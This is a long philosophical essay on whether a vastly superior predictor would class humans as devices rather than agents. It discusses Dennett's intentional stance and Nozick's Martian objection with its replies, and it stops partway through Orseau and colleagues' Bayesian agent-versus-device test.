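# Would a far more capable predictor see humans as devices rather than agents?

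## Two ways to predict a person, and the question they raise

An observer can predict what a person will do in at least two ways. One is to ask what the person wants and believes, and work out what would make sense for someone in that position. The other is to treat the person as a physical object and use the laws of nature to work out what it will do next. People use the first method on each other all day, but nobody has ever been able to use the second on a whole human being. Some philosophers and computer scientists define an agent, roughly, as something whose behaviour is easier to predict from its goals than from its mechanism. A machine that was good enough at physical prediction might gain nothing from thinking about people's goals, and under such a definition it would then have no reason to count people as agents.

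A commuter normally leaves home at eight. One Tuesday her phone shows that roadworks will slow the bus to the station, so she puts on her coat at twenty to eight. A neighbour who knew about the roadworks could have predicted this by reasoning that she wants to catch the 8.25 and believes the bus will be slow, so she will leave early. The prediction takes a few facts and little thought, and it would still hold if many of the details changed. She would leave early whether she read the news or heard it on the radio. If the bus were not running at all, the same reasoning would lead the neighbour to expect her to call a taxi. But the neighbour cannot predict which hand she will use to open the door.

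Suppose a predictor (any observer or machine that forecasts a system's behaviour) has a complete record of her body at seven o'clock, down to the state of each nerve cell, and of the light about to reach her eyes from the screen. It calculates how signals from her retinas spread through her brain and change which motor neurons fire, and how the muscles of her legs and one arm then contract in an order that carries her through a doorway. The calculation makes no reference to a train. The forecast includes which hand she uses, and it would still be correct if she fainted in the hall, when the neighbour's would be wrong. However, it needs measurements and computing power far beyond anything available. The neighbour has used a goal-based model, which predicts a system by giving it goals and beliefs, while the imagined predictor has used a mechanistic model, which works from parts and causes alone.

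### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave this contrast its standard form, starting with a chess computer in *Intentional Systems* (1971). An opponent who knows the program can work out the machine's reply by following its instructions by hand. An opponent who knows the circuitry could in principle trace the electrical energy through the machine until a piece of type strikes the paper. An opponent who knows neither can still ask which move would be best and expect the machine to play it. Dennett called these the design stance, the physical stance and the intentional stance, respectively. The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict by following the instructions, so a player's best hope was to treat the machine much like an intelligent human opponent.

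Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) set out the stances in general terms. An observer who takes the physical stance finds out what a system is made of and what is acting on it, then applies physics. A cook does this on a small scale when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. An observer who takes the design stance ignores the material and assumes that the thing will work as its makers intended. Anyone can look at an alarm clock and say when it will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, the observer can no longer rely on the design and has to go back to physics.

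The intentional stance has more steps. The observer treats the object as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. These beliefs are mostly the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. The observer then works out what it ought to want, which for humans starts with things like survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. Finally, the observer predicts that the object will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as circumstances require.

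The intentional stance often yields a short list of likely actions. A typical chess position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering. An observer using the stance can't predict a stock trader's exact purchases, but may be able to predict confidently that the trader will not buy utilities today. Dennett considers this coarseness a strength, because it lets an observer predict systems whose details are out of reach.

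### The lectern and the thermostat

We can explain any object's behaviour by giving it goals if we choose the goals after seeing what it does. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room. If we assume that it is fully rational, believes it is at the centre of the civilised world, and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes the point more generally. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes, used to represent formally what an agent wants, and one that scores every outcome zero is consistent with any behaviour.

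Dennett doesn't count the lectern as a believer because attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power. We already knew that it would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. For people, animals and computers, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to make a prediction.

A working thermostat is a harder case. The intentional stance does predict its behavior, since it turns off the boiler as soon as it "believes" that the room is warm enough. Dennett grants it about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, but denies that they have most of the content this description suggests. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, because the same mechanism, attached to other things, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. He calls it about as degenerate a case of an intentional system as could hold anyone's attention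 for more than a moment. But he sees no single point above it at which real belief begins. If the thermostat could also see occupants shivering, knew enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December, and could buy its own fuel from the cheapest dealer, its inner states would be much harder to reinterpret as being about anything except heating that room. Enough additions of this kind would eventually produce something like a person.

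In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare mechanical descriptions of a system with descriptions of it as having a goal. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". A falling stone is easier to classify as a device, since Newton's laws give its path directly, while "it wants to reach the ground" leaves the shape of the path unexplained. The policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is at the other extreme. Its mechanical description is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is one short phrase. The network can choose strong moves by reacting to the board without searching ahead, so on this approach a system can be labelled an agent even if it doesn't deliberate. Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison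 into a Bayesian calculation, in which a "device" is a system better described by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs.

### Useful to whom?

If usefulness decides whether a system is an agent, the answer depends on who is using the description. A householder may find it handy to think about what the thermostat is trying to do, while an engineer who understands the mechanism has less need to. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) summarizes Dennett's proposal as interpreting a system as an agent if the intentional stance improves our predictions beyond those of the physical stance. (A POMDP is a standard mathematical model of decisions made under incomplete information.) The word "our" makes the definition observer-relative, so the same system can be an agent for one observer and a device for another without either being mistaken, just as a box can be too heavy for one person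 to lift but not for another. Orseau and colleagues accept this and attribute it to the observer's prior knowledge and how efficiently the observer can apply each stance. The verdict need not be arbitrary, because once the observer's knowledge and computing power are fixed, it is a matter of fact whether attributing goals to the system improves that observer's predictions.

Computer science had its own early version of the idea. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, argued that ascribing beliefs and wants to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to a thermostat (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, but conceded that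 the benefit was modest, since anyone can understand a thermostat without them. He preferred to ascribe no beliefs to stones, because the simplest account of something that never changes or does anything contains none.

McCarthy then asked why anyone would ascribe beliefs to a program whose complete code they had, and gave six reasons. The program's state at a given moment may be hidden. A simulation may run a billion times too slowly. Ascribing beliefs may give us general statements that no finite number of simulations could establish. The beliefs may be easier to understand than the code. They may also be closer to what the designer had in mind, which makes faults easier to find, and they may be a good way to describe how one program differs from another. All six reasons, he wrote, come from limits on our ability to acquire knowledge, use it for prediction and generalise. A far more capable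 predictor would overcome some of those limits sooner than others. Better sensors could reveal hidden states, and faster computers could speed up simulation. The reason about general statements seems more likely to remain, because even a billion simulated commutes would not by themselves provide a general statement about how commuters respond to delays.

Dennett resisted the observer-relative reading of his view. He thought it intolerable that something should be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. He held that observers are free to choose a stance, but that how well it works is an objective fact. The strongest challenge to that answer is the philosopher Robert Nozick's objection about Martians so clever that they would not need the intentional stance.

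Later writers disagree about whether agency is relative to a perspective. Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system counts as an agent depends on several choices besides the measure of usefulness, such as where to draw the system's boundary (for example, whether a stick is part of the person holding it). *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) treats the stance as optional, allows many agent interpretations of the same system, and questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if agency depends on the frame, it is a feature of the perspective and not an objective feature of the system. It ties agency instead to the highest of three classes of information processing inside the system. The objection identifies a real drawback of relative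 definitions but does not show that they are wrong. The drawback will be decisive for someone who wants "agent" to work like "mass", but may not matter to someone who only wants to know when it is useful to describe a system in terms of goals. The choice of definition matters here because a predictor's ability can affect whether a person counts as an agent only under a relative definition.

### Three questions inside one

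The question of whether a far more capable predictor would see humans as devices contains three questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

Whether the definition labels people devices depends on how the two ways of predicting them compare. If the predictor can forecast the commuter's every step from her nerve cells with negligible computation, then assuming that she wants to catch the train doesn't improve the forecast, and the definition changes her label from agent to device even though she hasn't changed.

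Whether the predictor would stop using goal concepts depends on what its model contains. Dennett observed in 1971 that one person can, without inconsistency, take the intentional stance towards a chess computer when playing against it, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. A predictor might likewise make its best forecasts from physics and still use goal concepts for quick estimates, for dealing with people, or for the general statements that McCarthy had in mind.

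Even if the predictor dropped goals altogether, its model would still contain the facts about what people want. Its simulation of the commuter would still respond to changed conditions. If the bus were cancelled, the simulated woman would call a taxi, and if she were told that the office was closed, she would take her coat off. Anyone who ran enough of these variations could work out that she was trying to get to work. Similarly, a molecule-by-molecule simulation of a cup of coffee may have no entry for temperature, but a physicist can still calculate the temperature from it. The goal would be embedded in the low-level detail, though no simple part of the model would stand for it.

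The coffee comparison makes the case look stronger than it is, though, because physicists agree on how to calculate a temperature and nobody has an agreed formula for wants. Charlie Steiner's online post *Humans aren't agents* illustrates the difficulty with another thermostat. While the vents are open, it behaves as if it wants the whole house at the set temperature. If the vents to the upper floor are blocked, it does nothing about them, so it behaves as if it wants only the downstairs warm. Steiner denies that the thermostat really wants either. A model that covers more situations has to be more concrete and less agent-like, until "wanting" is a veneer over physics. He thinks people are similar, since he would have acted like someone who wants fresh fruit in his ancestors' environment but eats Doritos in a modern one. If Steiner is right, a perfect simulation could contain every fact about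 what a person would do without settling which summary of those facts counts as what she wants. A reply under the post objects that people, unlike thermostats, can introspect on their desires. Steiner answers that introspection is better at producing talk than at producing a ranking of states of the world.

### Learning what people want

These questions matter in practice because some AI researchers hope to have machines learn what people want and act on it, an approach called value learning. According to the abstract reproduced in *New report* (2015), from the AI safety organization MIRI (Machine Intelligence Research Institute), the motive is that a superintelligent machine will act as programmed, but a formal specification may match its makers' intentions poorly.

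The main technique is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it, while the inverse version starts with behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell defined the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior", so the definition includes the assumption that the subject is good at getting what it wants. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) similarly says the standard approach models the human as a reinforcement-learning agent with its own reward function.

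The assumption is needed because behaviour alone doesn't show what a person wants. The commuter's leaving at twenty to eight is evidence that she wants to be somewhere on time only if we assume that she does what serves her wants, given her beliefs. Even then the inference is uncertain. In de Font-Reaulx's example, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf, and he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. Prior information that Ben hates anchovies would make the mistake more likely. Researchers can also assume that the person sometimes chooses badly, as Orseau and colleagues do. Both refinements still describe someone pursuing goals. Orseau and colleagues add that inferring a person's intentions in this way does not settle whether to class the system as an agent or a device. The same method would also produce a reward function for a thermostat.

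A value learner that did without the premise and simply copied people could at best match human performance, as Rohin Shah's post *What is ambitious value learning?* explains. "Ambitious" value learning instead seeks an explicit utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes by how much people care about them, so that an AI can do better for people than they could do for themselves. A mechanistic model would be enough to copy the commuter's morning, but to point her to a faster route she has never heard of, a machine has to represent in some form that she is trying to reach the station. Steiner accepts that need but rejects the shortcut of telling a computer to assume that humans are agents and infer their values. He thinks the machine will have to learn one particular way of describing people in terms of desires and beliefs, and may have to learn it from how people describe themselves.

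## Nozick's Martians and Dennett's answer

The philosopher Robert Nozick turned the far more capable predictor into an objection to Dennett's account of belief. Dennett reports it in *True Believers* without saying where Nozick made it. It goes like this:

1. Beings of vastly superior intelligence arrive from Mars. To them we are what simple thermostats are to clever engineers.
2. They predict everything we do from physics. On Wall Street, where we see brokers and bids, they see subatomic particles, and they can work out days in advance which ink marks will appear on the paper tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average.
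3. They never have to treat any of the moving bodies as having beliefs or desires.
4. A thing counts as a believer only if treating it as one gives the observer predictive power that the observer would otherwise lack.
5. Relative to the Martians, then, we are no more believers than a thermostat is. We are believers only for observers who share our intellectual limitations.

The fourth step causes the problem, and Dennett seems to have supplied it himself. McGregor and Chrisley (2020) explain in *The Physical Mandate for Belief‑Goal Psychology* that he needed something like it to exclude the lectern. People pass the test only because we have no other practical way to predict most of what they do, whereas the Martians have one.

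Dennett grants that such Martians could forecast the human future. He sets quantum indeterminacy aside as a minor complication, because the objection would stand even if the Martians had exact probabilities instead of certainties. His four replies variously concern the label people get, the concepts a predictor uses and the information its model contains.

### The strategy works whether or not anyone uses it

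Dennett first replies that using the intentional stance is optional, but how well it works is an objective fact. Even if the Martians never ask what a broker wants, anyone who did ask would predict much of what he does.

Here Dennett is defending the label "agent". If an agent is anything the intentional stance would predict well, then being an agent doesn't depend on what other methods the observer has, and people are agents for Martians and humans alike. But the lectern would also be an agent, because the stance predicts it perfectly once we attribute to it a desire to stay where it is. We can exclude the lectern by requiring that the stance predict better than the observer could without it, but this also excludes people when the observer is a Martian.

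Dennett defines a true believer as a system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and "voluminously", and the second condition helps here. Attributing beliefs and wants to the lectern yields a single prediction, repeated for ever, whereas attributing a few to the commuter yields predictions about late buses, taxis and closed offices. But volume is not quite enough. Saying that a planet wants to follow a particular ellipse yields a prediction for every night of the next century, but only because the speaker has already put the whole ellipse into the desire. A test that ignores the observer's abilities would have to compare how much an attribution lets us predict with how much information we put into it.

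### The order for 500 shares

In Dennett's example, the Martians watch a stockbroker decide to order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he speaks. Dennett argues that they have missed a real pattern if they don't see that indefinitely many other movements and vibrations, including those of other people, would have had the same effect on the market. He compares them to someone who knows one spark plug in perfect detail but doesn't realise that many different devices would fit the same socket and run the engine equally well. Society, he says, has sockets of this kind. It also has pivot points, where what people do next depends on whether they believe or want a certain thing, and not on the countless other ways in which they may differ.

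The spark plug comparison supports only half of this. It shows that a description of finger movements does not pick out the category "an order for 500 shares". But many different devices can fill the same socket without having beliefs, so to get from there to beliefs and desires, Dennett also needs the claim about pivot points, which he asserts in a sentence and does not argue for at length.

If we accept Dennett's answer, we learn something about what there is to know about people, but not that the Martians would make worse predictions by ignoring it. They correctly predicted the broker's finger movements and the closing price. They would also have access to that information, since they could rerun their calculation with different finger movements, or with a broker who had read different news, and see which changes affected the closing price.

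Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks Dennett should have made more of this reply. He asks why anyone should explain an animal's behaviour by its wants when a chemical explanation is deeper and more precise. He finds Dennett sometimes answering that we don't know the chemistry, and sometimes that a choice of stance needs no justification. The first answer fails for the Martians, who would know the chemistry. Bennett prefers to answer that wants group together episodes that chemistry would not. He calls this the unity condition, and would allow talk of wants and beliefs only where it holds.

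He illustrates the condition with an imaginary sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. A simple trigger explains all of this behavior, so he attributes no beliefs to the creature. Another animal may seek food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. The situations in which it acts have in common only that each resembles one where it could get food, and its movements have in common only that they would tend to get it food there. We can't describe either group without mentioning food, so we can fairly say that the animal wants food. A thermostat fails the condition because a single mechanical description covers everything it does.

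As a definition of an agent, the unity condition would be much less sensitive to the Martians' powers, because faster computation does not give chemistry a single description of all food-seeking. But Bennett concedes that each episode, taken separately, has an explanation that is deeper, broader and, other things being equal, preferable. This is a large concession when the observer is a Martian, who can take every episode separately without tiring. Bennett also defends the grouping because it suits our interests and permits forecasts that are otherwise impossible, such as that the animal will go after that rabbit in one way or another. A Martian could make that forecast by simulating the chase, and it might not share our interests. The grouping would still exist, but a Martian would have reason to use it only if it wanted to know about food-seeking in general.

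### What makes a pattern real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explained what he meant by a real pattern using six printed frames of 900 dots each, in ten rows of ninety. A program drew the same design in every frame, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones along each row to make five black bars. It then added random noise, much more to some frames than to others, so that one frame was almost perfect and another looked like pure static.

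Someone can always send a friend a frame dot by dot, which takes 900 bits and which Dennett calls the bit map. For the nearly perfect frame, a shorter way is to describe the bars and then list the exceptions. Borrowing the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, Dennett says that data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than the bit map. The saving shrinks as noise grows. If 9 of the 900 dots are wrong, an efficient code can specify which ones in about 70 bits. If 225 are wrong, it needs roughly 730, which is still less than 900. If half are wrong, the list of exceptions alone takes about 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing. Dennett says that frame has no pattern left to discern, even though the same program drew it.

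Saying of a person that "she wants to catch the 8.25" is like describing an image as "five black bars". It compresses a great deal of behaviour but leaves exceptions, such as the morning she forgets her phone and goes back. Dennett adds that a pattern is real if a shorter description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it", so its reality doesn't depend on the observer. The description has to be shorter than the bit map, not better than the observer's other methods, so the pattern is just as real if Martians have a better method.

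The test also admits cases that the earlier argument needs to exclude. "It stays put" is a far shorter description of the lectern's behaviour than an endless record of its positions. A story about the lectern's love of the centre of the civilised world would be longer than "it stays put" but still shorter than the record, so it would pass too. To exclude it, we have to compare descriptions with each other as well as with the bit map, and the Martians' physics is then one of the descriptions we compare.

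Dennett illustrates what is at stake with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid perfectly. In principle, patterns on the grid could form a computer, on the order of ten trillion cells in size, that plays chess. An observer who realised what it was could predict its next move by asking what a good move would be, without calculating the state of trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

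Dennett calls this a stupendous compression, but the chess description saves two different things, length and calculation. If the data are just the moves, "it plays good chess" is vastly shorter than a list of ten trillion cells. If the data are every cell at every tick, the rule and the starting grid reproduce them all, and the chess description leaves nearly everything out. The description also saves calculation, but Nozick's Martians, who can do unlimited calculation, do not need that saving. Dennett acknowledges the point in a footnote, where he writes that predictions from the physical stance override those from the intentional stance but usually require an unmanageable amount of computation.

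Dennett also allows that one person's behaviour may contain more than one real pattern. In his example, Brown and Jones each interpret Ella by attributing beliefs and desires to her. Both predict her well in the long run and dismiss some failures as noise, but they disagree about which behaviour is noise. Even if Brown correctly predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones does not, Jones may be right in other cases just as serious. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about whose interpretation gives her real beliefs. So Steiner's doubt about what thermostats and people really want applies even to a Martian's perfect model, which could leave two good accounts of what Ella wants.

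### Mrs Gardner's telephone call

In *True Believers* Dennett also imagines a Martian and an Earthling in a prediction contest. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her half of the conversation makes it clear that someone dear to her is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks for a bottle of wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a large metallic vehicle with rubber tyres will stop on the drive and two human beings will get out, one carrying a bottle of alcoholic fluid in a paper bag.

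The Martian predicts the same thing, but only by calculating the physical events along the way, such as the car slowing down at an intersection five miles from the house to avoid a collision. The Earthling knows nothing about the intersection, yet correctly predicts that the human who got out to fetch the bottle will get back in. Dennett says this success would look like magic or fate to an observer without the intentional stance. He thinks the fatalists are almost right, because some patterns in human affairs do survive all sorts of physical disturbance, and those are the patterns we describe with beliefs, desires and intentions.

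A member of an Oxford audience pointed out that a Martian whose physical predictions included the Earthling would not be surprised, because it would have predicted the Earthling's prediction as well. Dennett agreed, but answered that the Martian would still be baffled by how a mechanism so cut off from the relevant events could produce a true sentence about them. His answer changes the subject from prediction to explanation. The Martian correctly predicted the call, the drive and the Earthling's sentence. If agents are defined by predictive success alone, its bafflement is irrelevant, so Dennett's reply cannot justify calling humans agents.

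Dennett's car example might still show that the Martian has a reason to acquire goal concepts, but McGregor and Chrisley dispute this. They replace the car with a rock at the top of a rugged slope that has a line painted across it halfway down. The Earthling sees that there is nothing for the rock to catch on, knows that it will end up at the bottom, and so predicts that it will cross the line. The Martian simulates every bounce and gets the same answer. If the Martian can only reason forwards from one instant to the next, it should find the Earthling's success with the rock just as miraculous as with the car. The rock has no beliefs, so even if the Earthling's predictions seem miraculous to the Martian, that doesn't show that it has overlooked beliefs.

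McGregor and Chrisley's remedy is to let the Martian reason from where things will end up to what must happen on the way. This explains the rock without mentioning minds, but it would not be enough to explain the car. Unlike a rock stopped by a wall, a driver who meets a closed road finds another, and the Martian could not learn from the slope of the ground that Mrs Gardner's words bear on where the car will go. So the Earthling still knows something the Martian does not. McGregor and Chrisley use their own thought experiment to ask whether a physicist could acquire this knowledge without starting from the idea of a mind. They also object that Dennett's account is circular, since he explains the intentional stance in terms of beliefs and desires, and then explains having beliefs in terms of the stance. So a Martian who asked what it was missing could understand the answer only if it already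 had the missing concept.

### The Martian's view of itself

Dennett noticed a flaw in his own contest. The Martian makes a wager with the Earthling, so it already treats the Earthling as having beliefs about the outcome and a wish to win, and it is hard to see how it could then miss the same pattern in other humans. He suggests a repair in which the Earthling learns Martian and competes in disguise. But he thinks the flaw is instructive, because an intelligent being can't take only the physical stance towards itself and those it hopes to learn from. It must take the intentional stance too. Dennett concludes that Martians might fail to recognise us as believers but could not lack the concepts needed to do so, because if they observe, theorise, predict and communicate, they view themselves as intentional systems.

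This reply concerns the predictor's concepts, and it is the only one of the four that gives the Martian a reason to have goal concepts regardless of what it is trying to predict. But it doesn't require the Martian to apply them to us. The Earthling's disguise works only because Dennett supposes that the Martians are chauvinists about their own species, and so admits that they could think of each other in terms of beliefs and of humans in terms of particles.

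The argument is persuasive for Martians who live in a society, argue and place bets, but weaker for a predictor that only forecasts. Dennett's list mixes activities that need some idea of another mind, such as communicating, with others that may not. Nobody supposes, for example, that a program that predicts tides regards itself as having beliefs about the sea. Dennett considers beings that have no use for communicating, predicting or observing, and replies that he can't see why we would call them intelligent. But he doesn't discuss a being that predicts superbly and does nothing else. Whether we would call that being intelligent matters little to the question of how it would see us.

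### People who reason badly

The argument so far has assumed that the pattern the Martians might miss is a pattern of rational action. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a reprint of an essay from the early 1980s, denies that rationality is what we look for. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change, we assume the boy isn't yet good at sums. If we treated the boy as perfectly rational, we would have to suppose that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, or that he wants to cheat. In another example, an astronaut sends his craft into a spin because he forgot about the pull of an asteroid he could see through the window. Stich says there is nothing odd about this explanation, though it makes no sense as a description of an ideal reasoner.

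Stich finds two lines of defence in Dennett. The hard line treats an error as a breakdown, and we leave the intentional stance to deal with it. Dennett sometimes supports this by arguing that evolution should have made us mostly rational. Stich replies that natural selection favours useful beliefs over true ones. An animal that falls ill after one meal may do well to avoid every food that looks similar, although most of its new beliefs are false. The soft line starts with the ideal and adds specific defects of memory or reasoning until the model fits the person. Stich thinks the soft line is much better, and it agrees with Dennett's instruction in *True Believers* to start with perfect rationality and revise downward. It also fits the later picture of a pattern with noise. But the model compresses less with each correction, so the objection reduces the advantage Dennett can claim for the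 intentional stance over a mechanistic description.

Stich would drop the ideal. He argues that we say what other people believe by comparing them to ourselves, so we can easily attribute beliefs to someone who makes familiar mistakes, but doubt whether someone who makes very strange ones has definite beliefs. On this account, the Martians might find it hard to say what we believe because they are unlike us, even if their computers were no better than ours. Belief attribution would again depend on the observer, but on how similar the observer's mind is to ours rather than on the observer's predictive power.

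Stich also thinks that when we call someone a believer, we are talking partly about what goes on inside them. Dennett had conceded that it would be unsettling to discover that some "people" were organic puppets controlled from Mars. Stich points out that this shouldn't unsettle us if belief is only a matter of prediction, since the puppets would be exactly as predictable from the intentional stance as anyone else. If Stich is right, calling something an agent means more than that it is easier to predict from its goals. Nozick's Martians would then be unusually good judges of whether we are agents, because they could see whether our brains contain the kind of states that our talk of beliefs assumes.

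### Could a better science do without beliefs?

Dennett assumes that there is a real pattern of beliefs and desires for a predictor to miss. Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, doubts that there is one. He regards our everyday talk of beliefs and desires as a theory, which he calls folk psychology. It has laws, such as that people who fear something want it not to happen, and like any theory it could be false. Eliminative materialism is the view that folk psychology is fundamentally false and that a completed neuroscience will displace it, as astronomy displaced the belief that a starry sphere turns around the earth every day.

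Churchland admits that ordinary people predict each other remarkably well. But he argues that folk psychology leaves much unexplained, including mental illness, sleep, memory, and how infants learn before they have language. He also argues that it has made no progress. We are hardly better at explaining people than Sophocles was, he says, and although people once explained the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury, they now use folk psychology only for humans and the higher animals.

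These arguments are not equally strong against Dennett's pattern. Most of the unexplained phenomena are not deliberate actions, and a model that predicts which train a woman will catch isn't refuted by failing to explain why she sleeps. The lack of progress is more worrying, since a theory with so many gaps ought to have improved in two thousand years. If Churchland is right, the Martians would miss nothing by ignoring our beliefs, and we would eventually ignore them too. Yet he also says that a Martian could justifiably ascribe the usual mental states to us by applying our folk psychology to our behaviour, even if its own mind were very different. So he agrees with Dennett that Martians could use these concepts, and he does not think they would have to learn them by introspection.

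In the 1970s the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued for keeping higher-level explanations, using the example of a peg and a board. The board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch wide. A cubical peg, fifteen-sixteenths of an inch on each side, goes through the square hole but not the round one, because peg and board are rigid and the diagonal of the peg's face, about 1.33 inches, is wider than the round hole. A physicist with enough computing power could instead compute every possible path of the peg's atoms and find that none leads through the round hole. Putnam held that this calculation either explains nothing or explains it badly, because it buries the relevant facts (rigidity, shape and size) under irrelevant ones. The geometrical explanation also applies to pegs and boards of any rigid material, while the atomic calculation would have to be redone for each.

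The peg example extends the share order's point from prediction to explanation. It is a good reason to think that Martians who knew only particles would understand less than they could, but not that they would predict less. It also only partly answers Churchland. He expects neuroscience to replace beliefs with general concepts of its own, not with a list of particles, and those concepts might group human actions better than "wants" and "believes" do. Besides, the peg's squareness follows neatly from the arrangement of its atoms, whereas Churchland predicts that beliefs will not follow neatly from anything in the brain.

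In *Real Patterns*, Dennett treats this as a bet. He agrees that neuroscience will explain more of the noise as it becomes more detailed, but a description nearly as long as the bit map would be too cumbersome for anyone to adopt in place of folk psychology. A new general description that is both compact and more accurate is possible, though he would want to discuss the odds. The Martians don't mind cumbersome descriptions, so only a compact rival matters for what their physics could tell us about ourselves. If there is one, a perfect simulation of the commuter would still predict everything she would do, but what she wants would be a poor question to ask about her. Similarly, an astronomer can predict where every star will appear tonight but can't say how fast the sphere carrying them is turning, because there is no such sphere.

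## A Bayesian test for telling agents from devices

To exclude the lectern, Dennett needs to compare descriptions of a system, but it is hard to weigh "it plays good chess" directly against a list of circuit states. Orseau and colleagues make the descriptions comparable by turning each into a prediction. They calculate how probable the system's actual behavior was under the goal-based descriptions and under the mechanical ones. They then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to turn those results into a probability that the system is an agent.

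### The two kinds of description

At each time step the system receives an input and produces an output, so after $T$ steps the observer has a sequence of inputs, $x$, and a sequence of outputs, $y$. A device description $d$ is a function that takes the inputs and outputs so far and returns a probability for each possible next output. For example, it might include the rule "if the room is below 20 degrees, turn on the boiler with probability 0.99." Multiplying the probabilities $d$ assigned to the actual output at each step gives $d(y \mid x)$, the probability of the whole output sequence given the inputs.

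The observer does not know which device description is right, and so takes a weighted average, or mixture, of many:

$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d \, d(y \mid x)$$

Here $w_d$ is the weight of description $d$ before any evidence, and the weights sum to 1. In the most general version, longer descriptions have smaller weights. As evidence accumulates, the descriptions that predicted well come to dominate the sum.

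An agent description starts from a reward function $u$, which scores each moment between 0 and 1. It also needs a model of the environment, which gives the probability of each observation after each action. From these the observer can work out the value of taking action $a$ after history $h$:

$$V_u(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u(h') + \gamma \max_{a'} V_u(h',a')\right]$$

The history $h'$ is $h$ plus the action and the observation that follows it, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible observations. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later reward count for less. The term with $\max$ is the value of the best next action $a'$, so an action's value depends partly on what it makes possible later. The best actions are those with the highest $V_u$.

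Real agents make mistakes, so Orseau and colleagues add an error rate $\varepsilon$. Suppose that $A$ actions are available and $B$ of them are equally best. The agent then takes action $a$ with probability

$$\pi_{u,\varepsilon}(a \mid h) = \begin{cases} (1-\varepsilon)/B & \text{if } a \text{ is one of the best actions} \\ \varepsilon/(A-B) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The observer does not know $\varepsilon$ either, and so averages over all error rates from 0 to 1, treating them as equally likely. The average has an exact form:

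$$\pi_u(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{T^+}^{-1} \prod_{k \text{ best}} \frac{1}{B_k} \prod_{k \text{ not best}} \frac{1}{A-B_k}$$

$T^+$ is the number of steps at which the system took a best action, and $B_k$ is the number of best actions at step $k$. The binomial coefficient $\binom{T}{T^+}$ is the number of ways to distribute the mistakes over the steps. One product runs over the steps at which the system took a best action, and the other runs over the remaining steps.

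Under this formula, the agent description can fit a path far better than blind guessing does, even when the system makes several errors. For example, suppose a path has 20 steps, with four possible moves at each step and exactly one of them best. Blind guessing gives any particular path a probability of about one in a trillion. The agent description gives the path a probability of 1 in 21 if the system never errs, and about 1 in 79 million if it errs five times.

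It remains to average over possible goals, with weights $w_u$, and to apply Bayes' rule:

$$M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u \, \pi_u(y \mid x) \qquad P(\text{agent} \mid x,y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_d(y \mid x) + M_g(y \mid x)}$$

Orseau and colleagues give "agent" and "device" a prior probability of one half each, and the halves cancel.

### A triangle and four balloons

They tried the test on a yellow triangle that can move up, down, left or right through a small grid with walls. The grid contains a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. Every goal in the agent class is to reach one of these balloons. The agent descriptions include the full map, so the best moves towards each balloon are easy to compute.

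The device descriptions use much less information. A device reacts only to its last move and to the cell it is facing, which may be a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons. That makes 24 situations, and about 280 trillion ways of assigning one move to each. The device mixture also allows for devices that respond unpredictably. In each situation it starts with all probability distributions over the four moves equally likely and updates them on what the triangle does. If the triangle has been in a situation $n$ times and made the four moves $n_1$, $n_2$, $n_3$ and $n_4$ times, that situation contributes a factor of

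$$\frac{3!\; n_1!\, n_2!\, n_3!\, n_4!}{(n+3)!}$$

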